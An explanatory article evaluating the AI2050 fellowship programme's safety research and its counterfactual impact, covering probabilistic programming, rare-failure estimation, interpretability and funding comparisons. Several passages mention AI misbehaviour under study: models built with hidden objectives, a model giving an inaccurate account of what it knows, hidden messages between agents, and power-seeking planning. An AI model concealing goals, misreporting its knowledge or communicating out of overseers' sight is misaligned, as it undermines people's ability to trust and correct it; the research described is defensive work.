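AI2050's fellows have worked on AI that people could prove safe, on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, and on ways to find out what information a model contains, including what its answers leave out. The programme's effect is much harder to show, because many of these researchers already had money, a reputation or their own organisation before they became fellows.

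### AI that people can check

Stuart Russell's safety project is the most ambitious, since he hopes to replace the way companies now build AI. He wants AI systems to be "well-founded", which he explains in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* as meaning that people can rigorously understand how a system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do. Deep learning, which trains a large neural network on examples, doesn't provide that understanding.

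Russell's alternative is probabilistic programming. A programmer writes down how events produce observations, including the parts that depend on chance, and the computer works backwards from the observations to their likely causes. A program for monitoring earthquakes, for instance, might describe where earthquakes tend to happen, how their waves travel and how often a detector misses one. It would then calculate the probability that an earthquake caused a given set of readings. People can read and correct each of these assumptions, which they can't do with the billions of numbers in a neural network. Russell plans to build AI agents from understandable components and use formal verification to prove that they are safe.

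The published work is more mixed than the plan. Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from 2023 and 2024 as products of the project. One is about inference in probabilistic programs, but another, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studies a neural network of the kind Russell wants to replace. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network in the chess program Leela considers future moves or only uses rules of thumb. They trained a small model, called a probe, on the network's internal activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

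The figure applies only to positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, and the study covers one network and one game. Still, the network learned to look ahead without being programmed to. That bears on problem 3, the control of very capable systems, because the fear of power-seeking AI depends on whether trained networks can plan.

Russell told Schmidt Sciences that he hoped to draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the large technology companies. This has not happened, and the leading companies still rely on deep learning. But four years of academic work could hardly have changed that, and his project page calls the approach an "alternative bet".

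### Failures too rare to test for

Roger Grosse works on what developers would need for a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. According to Schmidt Sciences, he wants to determine how a stage of training has changed a model, and to find a model's rare bad behaviours or put an upper limit on their probability.

Ordinary testing is bad at the second task. If a model misbehaves once in a million answers, a test of 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A service that handles a billion requests would produce the fault about 1,000 times.

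*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. Grosse is a co-author, and its acknowledgements name both AI2050 and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. The paper starts from a weakness in standard training, where a model writes answers, a second program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model writes it. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad answers, so the training has less and less effect on those that remain possible.

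Their method, RePULSe, trains another language model to look for the bad answers. It aims to draw them from this distribution:

target probability ∝ p × e^(−β × reward)

Here p is the probability that the main model would give the answer, the reward is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly the search favours bad answers. If β is 1 and one answer scores ten points below another, the formula multiplies the worse answer's odds relative to the better one by e^10, or about 22,000. Including p keeps the search on answers that the main model might give. RePULSe then lowers the probability of the answers the search finds, while standard training continues on the main model's own answers.

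The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a very small language model. The model had to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), and a continuation counted as bad if it contained anything from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard methods quickly reduced the probability of a bad continuation, but then progress levelled off. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. Each RePULSe training step needs about twice as much computation, so it got only half as many updates. In further experiments, RePULSe also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, and more resistance to adversarial attacks.

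This work is some way from a safety case. Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a bad output when the output was two tokens long, which took about 50,000 evaluations of the model. Each further token would multiply that number by about 50,000, so nobody could do the same for a paragraph. RePULSe lowers the probability of a bad output but doesn't prove a limit on it. It also needs a scoring program that can recognise a bad answer, and swear words are much easier to recognise than the "malign plans" in Grosse's project description.

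In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) come closer to estimating the risk itself. They measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful behaviour, then use the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen over far more queries than they tested. Grosse is an author of this paper too, and it fits his AI2050 project almost perfectly. But AI2050 probably had little to do with it, because he wrote it with colleagues at Anthropic and it appeared only two months after AI2050 announced his fellowship.

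### Looking inside models and auditing them

Jacob Steinhardt, a 2023 Early Career Fellow at Berkeley, uses language models to explain the behaviour of other AI models. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he describes a method that searches a large set of examples for pairs that a model represents in nearly the same way although they mean different things, such as a man proposing to a woman and a woman proposing to a man. A thousand examples form almost 500,000 pairs, so even a small set can include many that the model might confuse.

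A language model then suggests patterns in the mistakes, and the researchers check them because they are not always right. If the suggested pattern is that a vision model confuses the positions of two objects, the model should also misjudge which side of a lane marker a car is on. If it does, the fault is probably general.

Steinhardt expects that smaller models will be able to explain larger ones, because the task is narrow and training data is plentiful. He also gives Schmidt Sciences a reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. One model replied that it had no information about him, although its internal activity included a representation of UC Berkeley, where he works. The reply was harmless, and he attributes it to training meant to prevent false statements, but it shows that a model's account of what it knows can be wrong.

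Adam Gleave looks for more dangerous kinds of concealment. His team will build models with hidden objectives and then develop tools to find and remove them, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), an announcement by his organisation, FAR.AI. Since the researchers know what they have hidden, they can tell whether a tool works. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

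Francis Bach, a 2026 Senior Fellow, plans to audit AI systems from outside. ELLIS describes a separate layer that checks a system's behaviour and its results in controlled tests against explicit safety constraints. The layer would assess whether the evidence supports an action, whether the system needs more information, or whether it should defer. This might work even on models whose internals a company keeps secret. But someone still has to write the constraints, and Leech and colleagues found it very hard to write a specification for "safe".

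Maksym Andriushchenko, an Early Career Fellow in the same cohort, will work on measuring the capabilities and risks of AI. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have used benchmarks he co-wrote, according to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* also lists the risks of automating AI research and measuring how well AI agents handle long tasks among his interests.

Several recent projects are about AI agents that work together, a topic the 2023 hard problems list barely covers. Sahar Abdelnabi in Tübingen studies agents that trust one another too much. Daniel Fried at Carnegie Mellon wants agents to be able to verify each other's commitments in a way that people can follow, according to Kohlhaas. In his project on hidden messages between agents, Christian Schroeder de Witt aims for designs that are secure from the start, according to the University of Oxford.

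David Danks's project is on AI and changing values. Such change is a problem for alignment in general, because a system that fits people's values today may not remain beneficial. According to the UVA School of Data Science, he plans to produce guidance for designing and governing AI that takes this into account. Like the other 2026 awards, his is too new to have produced results.

### Transluce, Liquid AI and World Labs

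When Schmidt Sciences announced the 2024 fellows, it mentioned Transluce, Liquid AI and World Labs, organisations that earlier fellows had founded or helped to found. Naming them in the announcement suggests that the programme deserves some of the credit, though Schmidt Sciences did not say that AI2050 was responsible for them.

The evidence that the programme made a difference is strongest for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. AI2050 announced Steinhardt's fellowship in March 2024, and Lessie AI, a website of professional profiles, says he started Transluce that July. The laboratory also works on nearly the same subject as his fellowship project. Transluce has since become influential. In November 2026, OpenAI named it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four embedded assessors, outside groups that examine the company's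 work within an agreed scope and publish their findings.

But four months is a short time for a grant to produce a new laboratory, so Steinhardt may well have been planning it already. The fellowship was worth at most $300,000, which could pay for some early research but not for a laboratory of any size. He had also made his name before AI2050. According to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he had worked at OpenAI, written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and designed MMLU, a widely used test of AI models. The paper and the test were joint projects that came out years before his fellowship.

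It is harder to credit AI2050 with Liquid AI, because the technology behind the company, liquid neural networks, predates the programme. Daniela Rus and her colleagues had published work on it by 2020. She became a fellow in February 2022, and the company followed in 2023. The fellowship may still have helped her develop the idea.

Fei-Fei Li had been a leading figure in computer vision for more than a decade when she became a fellow in 2023. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces. The company had raised $230 million from investors by September 2024, compared with about $1 million for a fellowship. World Labs does not work mainly on safety, so it would be weak evidence of AI2050's effect on safety even if the programme had made the company possible.

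Some fellows had founded their organisations before AI2050 chose them. Dan Hendrycks already led the Center for AI Safety, and Gleave already led FAR.AI. The programme may have helped them do more research, but the organisations are not its achievement.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

A funder that picks successful people will have successes to report even if its money changes nothing. To show that the money made a difference, it would need to know what the same people would have done without the award.

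Several fellows would probably have done similar work with other money. Russell held an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship in 2019 for "Provably Beneficial AI", according to the Carnegie Corporation's *Stuart Russell*. His film about autonomous weapons, *Slaughterbots*, came out in 2017 and had about 75 million views online. Andriushchenko had Google and Open Philanthropy fellowships for his doctorate. Coefficient Giving then gave him $1 million for his safety research before AI2050 chose him, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*.

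The later award can still be useful. It can pay for another doctoral student or a larger experiment, or let a researcher try something that the first funder would not support. The RePULSe paper had two funders, and it might have needed both or only one of them.

Studies of other science funding suggest that such awards can have real effects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports biologists for years at a time and gives them a good deal of freedom to change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared these biologists with similar scientists who had won other prestigious early-career awards. It estimated that the institute's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. However, the institute's support is much more generous than an AI2050 fellowship, and the institute may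 be good at spotting people who are about to do their best work.

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who scored just above or just below the cut-off for a grant, and who were therefore about equally good. Over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. An early award can therefore advance a career without improving the science, if it mainly decides which of two equally good researchers gets the next grant.

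Outsiders could use the first study's method to compare Early Career Fellows with winners of other awards for young computer scientists. Only AI2050 could attempt the second, because outsiders don't know which nominees it narrowly rejected. Either comparison would take time, because 56 of the 127 fellows were new in 2025 or 2026 and have published little from their projects.

### AI2050 and grants aimed at safety

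Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research directly. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for the subject. The money went to 27 projects, according to Wikiwand's *Schmidt Sciences*, an average of about $370,000 each. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, who is working on technology to reduce the risks of AI, and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member who studies attacks on AI systems. They were at least as well established as AI2050's Senior Fellows, so the counterfactual problem applies to these grants too. The open call for the Science of Trustworthy AI programme followed in 2026.

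*Braver, Newer Science*, a set of Schmidt Sciences slides (Mahesh 2025), describes AI2050 as supporting "exceptional people" and Trustworthy AI as starting from a technical task. Other funders have made more specific requests. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a British government research agenda, asks for ways to estimate the likelihood of rare but dangerous behaviour, which is close to Grosse's subject. Open Philanthropy asked for harder tests of dangerous capabilities because the existing ones were inadequate.

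A narrow call for proposals lets a funder compare several answers to the same question and return to it if none of them works. AI2050 has to weigh an auditing method against a drug discovery project, and nothing in its design ensures that anyone works on the most urgent safety problem. But it can support projects like Danks's that a technical call would leave out.

AI2050 is a fairly small funder of safety research. Its awards average about $12.5 million a year across all subjects. Three of its ten hard problems concern safety, so a rough guess is that a third of the money, or about $4 million a year, goes to safety. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on a single call for technical safety research. For most technical safety researchers, AI2050 is therefore one of several possible sources of money.
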